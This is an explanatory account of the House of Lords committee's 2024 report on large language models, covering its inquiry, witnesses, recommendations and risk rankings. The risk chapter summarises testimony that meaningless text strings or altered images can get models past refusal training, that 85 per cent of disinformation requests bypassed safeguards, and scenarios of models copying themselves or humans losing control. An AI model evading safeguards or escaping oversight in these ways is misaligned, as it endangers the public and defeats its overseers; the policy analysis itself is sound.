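# The House of Lords report on large language models and generative AI (February 2024)

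## The committee, its inquiry and the report in outline

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is a parliamentary report on how the United Kingdom should respond to the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee published it on 2 February 2024, three months after the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety. Its members were optimistic about the technology and supported the government's general approach, but they thought ministers had recently focused too much on a narrow set of extreme risks. They wanted the government to give more attention to commercial opportunities, crimes that the new tools make easier, the market power of a few large firms, and the writers and artists whose work developers use without permission. Ministers denied that their focus had become unbalanced. The committee's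 forecasts cover the three years to February 2027.

### The committee and the force of its reports

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its members do much of their detailed work in select committees, which take evidence on a subject and make recommendations. According to UK Parliament's public guide *Lords select committees*, a committee usually has 12 members, and the government must answer each report in writing. Committees in the elected House of Commons mostly examine the work of government departments. According to UK Parliament, the Lords has permanent committees on broad subjects and also sets up special ones that study a single current issue and finish within a year.

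The Communications and Digital Committee is a permanent committee, which the House appoints each session to consider "the media, digital and the creative industries" and to raise matters of concern with Parliament and the public. This remit probably helps to explain why the report has a chapter on copyright, since the committee regularly deals with broadcasters, publishers and musicians. The committee had recently reported on the creative industries and on digital exclusion, and it repeated findings from both reports. For this inquiry it had thirteen members, a staff of three and a specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative peer and former Leader of the House of Lords, had chaired it since January 2022.

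A select committee cannot make policy. The government has to reply to its recommendations but need not follow them, and there is no firm deadline for the reply. The government has undertaken to respond "if possible, within two months of publication", as Lord Lexden reminded the House in January 2015. Stowell, the minister who answered him, offered to take up cases of delay with her colleagues, according to Hansard (2015), the official record of debates. Delays remain common. In a written answer, the Leader of the House counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 that ministers had not answered in time (UK Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026). The Commons has the same two-month convention. A Deputy Speaker there said she had no power to compel a department to respond, in reply to an MP whose committee was still waiting (Hansard, *Point of Order*).

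A committee has publicity, a right to a written answer and, in the Lords, a debate. It also competes with other committees for ministers' attention. This report was one of 57 from Lords committees in 2023–24, according to UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?* (2024).

### The technology in brief

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict sequences of words. This lets it write, summarise, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Developers first gather the text, often with automated crawlers that copy web pages. They then train the model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Many then fine-tune it, training it further to improve its performance or adapt it to a particular task. The committee pointed out that LLMs are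 designed to produce plausible text rather than accurate statements about the world, which is partly why they sometimes invent answers ("hallucinations"). Developers also cannot always trace how a given input led to a given output.

LLMs are a type of foundation model. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Some foundation models handle images or video as well as text. Generative AI means systems that create text, images or other media. The committee's examples of LLMs were OpenAI's GPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA, all of which their makers have since replaced.

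The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, such as a website. The developer of an open access model publishes the weights, and sometimes the code and training data, so that others can download and alter the model. The committee preferred "open access" to the more common "open source" because people disagree about what "open source" means. It also treated openness as a matter of degree, and borrowed a diagram from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The diagram runs from systems that developers kept for internal research, such as DeepMind's Gopher, through GPT-3, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's servers, to BLOOM, which the BigScience project released in full. Openness matters for policy because a developer who has published a model has fewer ways to recall or repair it if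 something goes wrong.

### British AI policy in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the British government spent much of the following year working out its response. On 29 March 2023 it published a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator. They expected existing regulators to apply five principles, without statutory force, each in its own sector:

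- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Central teams in government would support the regulators and keep their work consistent. Copyright, skills and computing power fell outside the White Paper's scope.

On the same day the government announced a taskforce on foundation models. In April it promised £100 million for the taskforce, now called the Foundation Model Taskforce, to speed up British capability, secure some of that capability under national control and encourage the use of safe models. In June the Prime Minister announced a global summit on AI safety, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, chose the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to head the taskforce.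 On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier AI" being the term for the most capable general-purpose systems. At the AI Safety Summit on 1–2 November the government confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models. The work on public sector use and British capability stayed in DSIT. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

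DSIT announced in July that it had disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and adoption of AI since 2019. The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was disbanded in September. The committee listed these events in order and concluded that the government's main interest had moved away from balancing innovation with risk and towards safety. Ministers rejected this interpretation.

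### What the committee asked, and what it left out

The committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023, the same day as DSIT's announcement about the AI Council. It wanted to know what needed to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to the opportunities and risks of LLMs. The call for evidence divided this into six questions. Two were about how LLMs were likely to develop and what their greatest opportunities and risks were. Three were about domestic regulation: whether the White Paper dealt adequately with LLMs, whether regulators had enough expertise and money, and what other options existed. The last was how the British approach compared with those of the European Union, the United States and China.

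Stowell's statement at the launch, in UK Parliament's *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), already contained much of the report's eventual argument. Before the committee had heard any witnesses, she said that "the most scary of predictions" about AI must not distract from the most pressing concerns, and that the inquiry should be clear about who wields power as the models spread. She also warned against jumping to conclusions amid the hype, and her early views do not make the report's conclusions wrong. But the chair, at least, was already emphasising near-term harm before the inquiry took evidence, which matters when judging how far that evidence moved the committee.

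The committee chose LLMs as "a comparatively contained case study" of generative AI and looked at other generative systems in less depth. It heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It also considered whether Parliament should pass a comprehensive law on foundation models, and decided against one for the time being because the technology was too new, the uncertainties were too high and the danger of accidentally stifling innovation was too great. This decision was not a verdict against an AI act, since the committee rejected only extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs. It said that broader AI legislation might come later, but placed that question outside the inquiry and took no position on it.

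### The Goldilocks problem

The report's first chapter takes its title from the tale of Goldilocks, which the committee used to illustrate the difficulty of regulating a technology at the right time and with the right degree of strictness. Its example of too much regulation too early was the "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor car. Its example of too little too late was the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 but not compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

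The two examples show that regulating too early and regulating too late can both do harm. They are less useful for deciding which mistake is more likely in a particular case, because both are obvious only in hindsight, and the committee itself described policymakers as having "limited foresight of market developments". The harms also differ, because Parliament can repeal a needless red flag rule that slows an industry down, but nothing can reverse the deaths that seatbelts would have prevented. Someone who thinks the worst outcomes of AI are irreversible will therefore favour early rules more strongly than the image of a happy medium suggests.

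The committee's middle way was to hold off on a law for LLMs while moving quickly on technical standards, audits, better-equipped regulators, and compulsory safety tests for the most dangerous models. It wanted the tests to come with powers to suspend a release or order a recall, which would presumably need their own legislation.

### The recommendations

The report ends with 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations. The committee condensed them into ten headline recommendations:

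1. Prepare quickly for a long period of international competition and technological turbulence.
2. Guard against regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms under regulation and not the public. Make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and tighten governance and transparency in DSIT and the AI Safety Institute.
3. Treat the arguments for open and closed models with care. Review the security implications at speed, but do not let new rules stifle competition.
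4. Rebalance strategy towards opportunity, or risk depending on overseas firms for a critical technology.
5. Boost opportunities through computing power, skills and support for companies that grow out of university research. Explore a "sovereign" LLM for the public sector, built to high security and ethical standards.
6. Support copyright. Resolve the dispute over training data, by legislation if necessary; let rightsholders, the people and firms who own copyright, check whether developers have used their work; and invest in large datasets that developers can license.
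7. Address immediate risks, with faster action on cyber security, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, and better safeguards against discrimination, bias and breaches of data protection.
8. Review catastrophic risks, for which no agreed warning signs exist, and make safety tests mandatory for models that combine high risk with high impact.
9. Empower regulators by staffing the central support teams, giving some regulators powers to investigate and punish, and reviewing who is legally liable when a model causes harm.
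10. Regulate proportionately, learning from the US, the EU and China without copying them, and begin with accredited standards and common methods of audit.

The report's 61 detailed points vary widely in how easily anyone could check later whether they had been met. Few carry a deadline. For example, the committee set a deadline of spring 2024 for the talks on a voluntary copyright code, and wanted people in high-profile AI posts to confirm within six months of appointment that they had dealt with their conflicts of interest. Others, such as the call for "a more positive vision", are so vague that a minister could claim to have met them immediately.

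### The documents in order

The government issued two easily confused responses in 2024, one in February to its own White Paper consultation and one in May to the committee. The dates below for the committee's papers come from UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the official index of the inquiry.

- 7 July 2023: the committee opened the inquiry and invited written evidence, with a deadline of 5 September. Hearings began in September and finished on 28 November.
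- 2 February 2024: the committee published its report as HL Paper 54.
- 6 February 2024: the government published its response to the White Paper consultation. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, appeared before the committee the same afternoon; the transcript is the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024).
- 2 May 2024: Parliament published the UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), a month later than the two-month target, along with a letter from Donelan dated 17 April. Stowell replied the same day. UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* quotes her description of the work on copyright as "inadequate and deteriorating".
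- 16 May 2024: Donelan (2024) answered Stowell by letter, mainly on copyright, competition and research funding.
- 21 November 2024: the Lords debated the report on a motion to "take note" of it, which Stowell moved. A Labour government had by then replaced the Conservative one, and its science minister, Lord Vallance of Balham, gave the reply, which is in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

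## Who gave evidence and who did not

A select committee gathers evidence mostly by inviting people to answer questions in public and by accepting written submissions from anyone else. For this inquiry, the committee held 13 hearings, received 119 written submissions and wrote to ten regulators. It also met small businesses at a roundtable, visited Google and University College London (UCL), and read a good deal of published work.

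Questioning witnesses is a good way to find out what an organisation is doing or what it wants, because someone from that organisation has to answer on the record. It is a much weaker guide to what experts in general believe, because the committee chose its own witnesses. The report doesn't list people who declined an invitation, so a person's absence could mean that they refused or that they were never invited.

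### The hearings

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee lists its 41 oral witnesses in an appendix to the report. They are grouped below by main affiliation.

| Affiliation | Witnesses | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 9 | DSIT (3, including the minister), Government Office for Science, Frontier AI Taskforce, Competition and Markets Authority, Equality and Human Rights Commission, Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom |
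| AI developers and platforms | 9 | Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla.ai, Stability AI |
| Other firms, investors and trade bodies | 11 | Air Street Capital, Applied XL, BT, Clifford Chance, Digital Catapult, Holistic AI, Logically, NCC Group, Publishers Association, RELX, techUK |
| Universities and institutes | 12 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute (2), Center for Strategic and International Studies, and the universities of Brunel, California (Berkeley), Cambridge, Columbia, Georgetown, Glasgow, Southampton and York |

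A few witnesses fit more than one row. John McDermid was a professor at York and chairman of the company Rapita Systems. Jeremy Silver ran Digital Catapult, which the committee called "an accelerator institute" and which could equally be grouped with the other institutes. Phil Blunsom was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere. About half the witnesses came from business, whichever rows these three are placed in.

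Four of the nine witnesses from developers, representing Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI, had policy jobs. Such jobs include putting the company's case to governments, and large firms can keep staff available to do this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records that Rob Sherman, who spoke for Meta in 2023, returned to Parliament in February 2026 to discuss AI and human rights alongside a different Microsoft representative. Publishers had two witnesses. No trade union or society of authors, artists or musicians gave oral evidence.

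The way the committee grouped its witnesses also affected what it heard. Microsoft and Meta were the only witnesses at their hearing, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript for 14 November shows that Stowell wanted to hear how their business models and views on regulation differed. The copyright panel included no developer, only the two publishers' representatives, the legal academic Hayleigh Bosher and Arnav Joshi, a lawyer whom the committee cited mainly on data protection. Members questioned Meta, Google DeepMind and others about copyright at other hearings, but the two sides of the dispute never had to answer each other at the same hearing.

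### The written submissions

The submissions averaged about eight pages each. Because anyone may write in, this kind of evidence favours organisations with the staff to write it and a reason to do so. Many submissions combine expertise with a request. The Royal Statistical Society, for example, described itself in *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) as a body of more than 10,000 statisticians and data scientists, and asked for urgent public investment in two areas, one of them a new centre for AI evaluation.

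Rightsholders were the best organised group, sending 27 of the 119 submissions, or nearly a quarter. Twenty representative bodies, unions and licensing organisations wrote in, among them the Society of Authors, PRS for Music and the Publishers Association, which wrote twice. So did six companies that own large amounts of copyright material: DMG Media, the Financial Times, Getty Images, Guardian Media Group, RELX and Warner Music Group. The count excludes borderline cases such as the British Screen Forum, and also the IP Federation, which told the committee that licensing was not feasible for large-scale AI. The main developers and platforms (Google with Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI) sent six submissions.

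The 27 submissions are not all independent, because the British Copyright Council and the Creators' Rights Alliance are coalitions and some of their members also wrote separately. The number is good evidence that people who earn their living from copyright objected to what developers were doing, and strongly enough to organise. It is not much help in deciding whether training a model on copyright works breaks the law, since more submissions from the same industries would not have settled that.

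### Letters, visits and published work

The letters to regulators were the closest the inquiry came to a systematic survey. UK Parliament lists ten of them, all dated 14 September 2023, and all ten regulators replied in October. They covered communications, data protection, competition, financial conduct, banking, medicines, equality, examinations, solicitors and advertising. The committee asked each regulator how prepared it was, which let it compare the answers. But it approached only ten of about 90 British regulators, and each was describing its own readiness, with some reason to sound either competent or short of money.

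The written evidence probably includes these replies, since the ten submissions numbered LLM0098 to LLM0107 came from the same ten bodies. If so, they added less to the range of opinion than the total of 119 suggests.

The visits came after the last hearing. On 5 December nine members went to the London offices of Intuit, an American business software company. They heard from Mailchimp staff about its use of AI, then held a roundtable with small business owners and AI service providers. A week later members saw demonstrations by Google's health team and met academics and start-up founders at UCL. Such visits can teach members how people use a product, but the host decides much of what they see. Unlike with a hearing, readers cannot check who said what, because the committee published only short summaries.

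The committee relied heavily on the government's own publications. Its chapter on risk takes its scale of harm from the National Risk Register and draws repeatedly on papers that officials prepared for the AI Safety Summit. The committee therefore used the government's safety research to judge the risks while criticising ministers for concentrating too much on safety. This was not improper, since the government can be right about a danger and still give it too much attention. But the chapter is less independent of the government than its many footnotes might suggest.

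### Who spoke about extreme risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the main witness to argue that AI could threaten human survival. He appeared on 19 September with Blunsom, Lyric Jain of the counter-disinformation company Logically, and Chris Anley of the cyber security firm NCC Group. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript shows that the panel spent little time on the subject. Stowell warned the panel that not everyone would answer every question, then asked Blunsom and Russell whether LLMs posed a limited or an existential risk. Blunsom, whose company builds and sells LLMs, saw no strong existential risk from them. Russell partly agreed about current models but was much less reassuring about what might follow. After a short exchange with him, Baroness Harding brought the panel back to risks that might appear within one to three years. Jain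 and Anley, who worked on such near-term threats, never gave a view on existential risk.

Other witnesses covered parts of the subject. Ian Hogarth spoke for the government's taskforce, McDermid discussed how engineers make aircraft software safe, and Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, answered questions about warning signs. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, sent written evidence, but the committee cited it only on the cost of models and the supply of training data.

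Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised to let the government study their models early for safety research, as the Prime Minister announced in June 2023. Of the three, only Google DeepMind appeared before the committee in person. OpenAI sent a submission but did not send anyone to answer questions, and Anthropic is not in the list of witnesses.

The list also has no independent organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco or the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. It does include a submission from "AI Governance", with no further description. Russell founded a safety research centre at Berkeley, but he introduced himself to the committee only as a professor. The 5 September deadline probably does not explain these gaps, because organisations that missed it could apparently still take part. Carnegie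 UK (2023) apologised for sending its submission late, and the committee accepted it as LLM0096. OpenAI's submission is LLM0113, so it arrived after the regulators' October replies if the numbers follow the order of arrival.

Members, or at least their staff, did read some of the field's work. The footnotes include two publications by the Center for AI Safety, a paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and tests of autonomous AI agents by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, of the group now called METR. They also include two posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The report cites a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, for its statement that future models might be capable of much more advanced malicious activity.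 That post was about a possible breakthrough at OpenAI, so it is weak support for a forecast in a parliamentary report. Without a hearing, members also could not ask these authors what would change their minds or have them correct a misreading.

The committee had a defensible reason for giving the subject little time. Stowell emphasised "the here and now" at the first hearing, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript, and a specialist in long-term risk may have little to add about a period of three years. But the committee also concluded that existential risks were highly unlikely to materialise within a decade, and the missing witnesses matter much more for that judgement.

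### The interests of members and their adviser

Nine of the committee's thirteen members declared an interest. Six of them had ties to the arts, publishing or the press:

- Baroness Featherstone had formerly worked in the creative industries.
- Baroness Fraser sat on the boards of Creative Scotland and the British Library.
- Lord Hall chaired the City of Birmingham Symphony Orchestra and a start-up that makes documentaries, and was a trustee of several cultural charities.
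- The Bishop of Leeds was a trustee of the charity behind the Bradford Literature Festival.
- Lord Lipsey was a trustee of a music trust in Wales.
- Baroness Wheatcroft chaired the Financial Times appointments and oversight committee.

Most of these were charitable or public roles, which members of a committee on media and the creative industries tend to have. The roles may have made the members more receptive to the complaints of writers and musicians. Baroness Wheatcroft's role is the closest to the dispute, because the Financial Times was one of the rightsholders that sent evidence. On the technology side, Lord Kamall was an unpaid adviser to the Startup Coalition, which also sent evidence, and Lord Hall advised Qwilt, a cloud technology company. Stowell declared no relevant interests.

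The specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, was director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, which supplied two oral witnesses and a written submission. He also sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a software firm that wrote to warn against strict regulation. He agreed with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry and, while it lasted, to avoid work to influence policy on its core topics. The committee said he mainly gave technical advice. These arrangements reduce the risk that an employer gains from inside knowledge, but they cannot remove the influence of the adviser's own views about which technical claims are plausible, which is a limitation of relying on any single adviser.

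### Which conclusions rest on broad evidence

The committee often described the balance of its evidence in general terms, such as "the majority of our evidence", without counting. Its footnotes give some idea of which evidence it meant, but they may not list everything that members read or heard.

The report's criticism of the government's slow progress in supporting regulators is among its best supported. Regulators said in public what they did and did not know about the planned support teams, and the department supplied its own staff numbers. A few well-placed witnesses are enough for a factual question like this. The same goes for the finding that nobody had agreed on warning signs for catastrophic risk, which rests mainly on the answer of McLean, who was in a good position to know.

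The claim that LLMs would at first make existing crimes easier rather than create wholly new dangers has wider support. The committee cited three witnesses from companies, three regulators, two research institutes and a government assessment, which came to much the same view despite their different interests. Some of the striking details are less well supported. For example, Jain, whose company sells services against disinformation, estimated that a disinformation campaign that once cost at least $10 million would now cost about $1,000.

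The statement that most of the evidence pointed to a low likelihood of catastrophe within three years draws on a narrower set of sources. Its footnote cites the exchange with Blunsom and Russell and five written submissions, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, DSIT, Microsoft, Google with Google DeepMind, and OpenAI. Three of the five come from companies that develop the models. These companies have a stake in the question, though it is not obvious which way it would push them, since a developer might play down a danger to avoid regulation or stress it to keep smaller competitors out. Evidence from a few safety researchers outside the companies would have been a useful check.

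The view that existential risk was a distraction has even thinner support. The committee attributed it to "several stakeholders", and the footnotes name three: Joshi, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a company called Kairoi. The report cites one oral witness (Neil Lawrence of Cambridge), three written submissions and press coverage for the "mounting concern" about regulatory capture that members met "throughout" the inquiry. Lawrence had sat on the disbanded AI Council, which gave him inside knowledge and perhaps a grievance.

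The committee based its central argument, that ministers had moved too far towards safety, on its own timeline of government announcements and on a small number of critics, especially Wendy Hall of Southampton and the Open Data Institute. It also reported McLean's view that the work remained balanced, and listed several programmes that supported her. The committee appears to have miscited Russell. It gave his evidence as its first source when it questioned the growing focus on making "AI systems safe" at the expense of innovation, but he had used those words to argue that developers should design safe systems from the start instead of trying to add safeguards afterwards. He was asking for more demanding safety work, and nothing in that answer suggests that he wanted less of it.

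The committee's minor recommendation to review public funding for doctoral places in AI may have the narrowest evidence base of all. It came from the visit to UCL and a submission by David Barber, who directs the university's AI centre. UCL knew the problem first-hand, but it also stood to gain from a change. The committee cited no other university that had lost places and no response from the funding body.

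## How the report ranked near-term, catastrophic and existential risk

Chapter 5 of the report covers harms ranging from voice-cloning fraud to human extinction. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave priority to the crimes and abuses that LLMs already make easier. It asked for urgent research into catastrophic risks, and wanted ministers to keep monitoring existential risk without being distracted by it. The reasoning behind this order is less clear than the order itself, because the committee gave figures for severity but described likelihood only in words.

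### The scale of harm

The committee found little consistency in how governments and researchers described AI risk, so it adopted a common scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies the country should prepare for.

| Risk level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 | Millions of pounds |
| Limited | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 | Tens of millions of pounds |
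| Moderate | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| Significant | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 | Billions of pounds |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |

The committee said it used the scale approximately and did not try to repeat the government's full method. It considered all risks over the next three years, while the register covers two years for malicious acts and five for other events.

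The table's top level, catastrophic, has no upper limit, so it includes both an accident that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills a million. Existential risk, a threat to human life across the world, is a separate category not included in the table.

The committee also defined a catastrophe in more than one way. In the body of the chapter, it means any one of over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion of damage. The executive summary and the chapter's formal conclusion join deaths and damage with "and". A cyber-attack that caused £20 billion of damage and killed nobody would meet the first definition but apparently not the second. The committee's forecast of no catastrophe within three years is therefore much safer under the second definition.

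### Four near-term security risks

The committee listed five ways in which a model could cause harm. People might use it for an unsuitable task, such as diagnosing patients without proper checks. Criminals might use it to commit crimes, or it might malfunction. Organisations might gradually come to rely on it too much, and humans might lose control of a very capable system that pursued its own objectives. Almost all the near-term security risks come from criminal use. The committee expected their effects over three years to range from minor to moderate, and for each it described a "reasonable worst case", a bad outcome that is still plausible enough to plan for.

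On cyber security, the committee expected LLMs to help attackers write malicious code, build fake websites and clone voices to get past security checks. Chris Anley of NCC Group told the September hearing that his company had seen little or no direct evidence of AI in the incidents it dealt with, and that LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and capable, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript. The committee said, however, that even moderate gains could be costly against unprepared organisations. It cited the 2017 WannaCry attack, which affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. In the worst case, attacks would infect more of the systems behind critical public services or national infrastructure.

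Terrorists could use LLMs to translate propaganda and obtain instructions for attacks. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked on the website 4chan, users reportedly took two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech. The committee's worst case was a rise in attacks inspired by LLM-generated propaganda or made possible by LLM-generated weapons instructions. For comparison, it noted that terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021.

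Image generators, rather than LLMs, are the main concern with child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images, warned that offenders could download legal software and produce illegal images offline, undetected. AI images were still a small share of the total, but the committee feared that they might become too common for the police to cope with, and make it harder to find and help real victims.

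Disinformation alarmed witnesses the most. Stuart Russell listed it first among immediate risks. Lyric Jain said that when his company tested models with requests for disinformation, 85 per cent got past the safeguards. He said no tool could yet plan and run a whole influence campaign by itself, but the industry thought one might appear within 12 to 18 months. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wanted a public information campaign before the next general election, though she stressed that this was her personal opinion. The worst case was interference that damaged confidence in a national election and left people disputing the result for years.

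The rating of "minor to moderate" doesn't fit these cases well. WannaCry's cost would make it a "limited" event, which is within the range. But the scale measures only deaths, casualties and money, so it leaves out the abuse of a child or the loss of trust in an election. The committee also gave one range for all four risks without saying where each falls within it, and it is unclear whether the range includes the worst cases. An attack that disabled hospitals or power supplies could easily go beyond "moderate". The chapter later returns to infrastructure failure as a catastrophic risk.

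The committee wanted the government to expand its existing defences quickly in all four areas. Before publishing the report, it asked ministers whether they were already doing so. The ministers listed their programmes but declined to give details of any expansion.

### Bias and personal data

The chapter does not rate societal risks. LLMs learn from text that contains prejudice and reflects existing inequality, so they may repeat both when employers use them to sift job applications or banks use them to score borrowers. A system that consistently misdiagnosed patients from minority groups could cause deaths. The committee warned about trusting such systems by citing the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters.

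Two witnesses explained why the problem is hard to fix. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said complex social issues were difficult, even impossible, to quantify. Adriano Koshiyama, head of the audit firm Holistic AI, said companies had little commercial reason to put ethics first, and that many older systems remained in wide use despite well-known biases. The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to develop ways of detecting and reducing societal harm.

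The committee was concerned about data protection because models can repeat personal information from their training data, and this information is hard to remove from them. It was also concerned that an overseas insurer might buy a company with access to patients' NHS records. It asked the Information Commissioner's Office for clearer guidance on how data protection law applied to LLMs, and the health department for licence terms that would remain in force after a takeover.

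### Three routes to catastrophe

The committee thought a catastrophe might follow if someone deployed a highly capable model without enough safeguards. It described three routes that it considered among the most plausible.

In the first scenario, a model helps someone make and release a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited research by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, which found that LLMs could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

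The second route is destructive cyber tools. A future model might move around the internet with little supervision, break into systems, spend money and improve or copy itself. Research at the time suggested that no model could do this, but developers were making progress on the component abilities, and the committee did not rule out a sudden advance.

The third could happen without an attacker, if operators connected models to water, gas, electricity or military planning systems and a sudden failure caused a blackout or a lapse in security. Engineers might struggle to repair the failure because LLMs are so opaque. John McDermid of York contrasted this with civil aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. After the British air traffic control failure of 2014, they found the bug within 45 minutes. He did not think anyone could yet analyse LLMs in this way.

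Russell doubted that safeguards added after a model's initial training would be reliable. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by penalising it when it answers them, which he compared to saying "bad dog" until it stops. His research group and others had found that putting a string of meaningless text before a question, or supplying a picture of the Eiffel Tower with invisible changes, could make a model answer anyway. He contrasted LLM developers with nuclear plant operators, who must show that a serious failure would be extraordinarily rare before they may build.

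### Existential risk and what the witnesses said

The committee's existential scenario is gradual. Governments and companies build extremely intelligent systems into important institutions because each wants a political, economic or military advantage. Humans then lose control, either because they hand over decisions to systems they no longer understand or because the systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. To give a sense of scale, the committee quoted estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers, and more than 7 billion from an extinction caused by disease.

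The report set out the disagreement mainly through two witnesses, and shortened what both had said. It quoted Blunsom's remark that he saw no strong existential risk from LLMs, but left out the comparison that followed. He saw no risk that would need a national response on the level of those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. His full remark is still sceptical, but narrower than the shortened quotation suggests.

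The committee represented Russell's position more fully. It reported his view that LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that he could not say with any certainty that the remaining problems would take more than 20 years to solve. It left out his sentence just before the 20-year remark, which said that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. Five years from the hearing is September 2028, well within the decade covered by the committee's forecast.

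Russell regarded long-term planning as probably the biggest missing piece. He cited AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which can look 60 or more moves ahead. For a robot that sends a command to its motors every millisecond, that many steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People manage by planning in layers, so they decide to attend a meeting first and only later which foot to move. A machine that learned to plan this way would be much more useful and dangerous.

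He also described a danger that does not require superintelligence. AI systems, which talk to hundreds of millions of people, might slowly make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until the two sides went to war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths replied that this had "frightened the life out of me". The chapter omits this example, although it is closer to the inquiry's subject than the superintelligence scenario because it concerns systems that converse with the public, as LLMs do.

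The committee also cited surveys of people in the industry, some of which put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 per cent. It cited evidence from the Oxford Internet Institute that current capabilities were very different from those needed for an existential threat. It concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade.

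### What the probability words mean

British intelligence analysts use a fixed set of phrases for probability, each tied to a range of percentages. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for this work, calls the scale the Probability Yardstick. The committee did not cite the scale in the chapter, but several of its forecasts use the same phrases. At least one, "realistic possibility", is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely. The percentages below are from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

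| Phrase | Meaning on the yardstick | What the committee applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Existential risk materialising, with no period given |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Unexpected, game-changing leaps in capability |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% | Existential risk *not* materialising within a decade |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Existential risk *not* materialising within three years |

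On these figures, the report's statements about existential risk are inconsistent. If it is 80 to 90 per cent likely that nothing will happen within a decade, there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that something will, but a "remote chance" is no more than about 5 per cent. The chance that an event ever happens cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens within ten years.

If "remote chance" refers only to the next three years, the contradiction disappears, but the committee would then be putting the chance of a global threat to human life by early 2034 at between one in ten and one in five, which seems unlikely to be what it meant. Members probably thought the risk was very small over both periods but felt less sure about the longer one. Under PHIA, analysts state how likely an event is and separately rate their confidence in that judgement as high, moderate or low. "A remote chance within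 ten years, with low confidence" would have been clearer, and might have discouraged readers from treating the ten-year forecast as a firm finding.

The forecast for catastrophic risk is even vaguer. The committee said catastrophes were "not likely" within three years, a phrase the yardstick does not define. The nearest phrase it does define, "unlikely", means 25 to 35 per cent, and the committee presumably had a much lower figure in mind for an event that would kill thousands. Without a number, it is difficult to say how strongly three years without a catastrophe would support the forecast.

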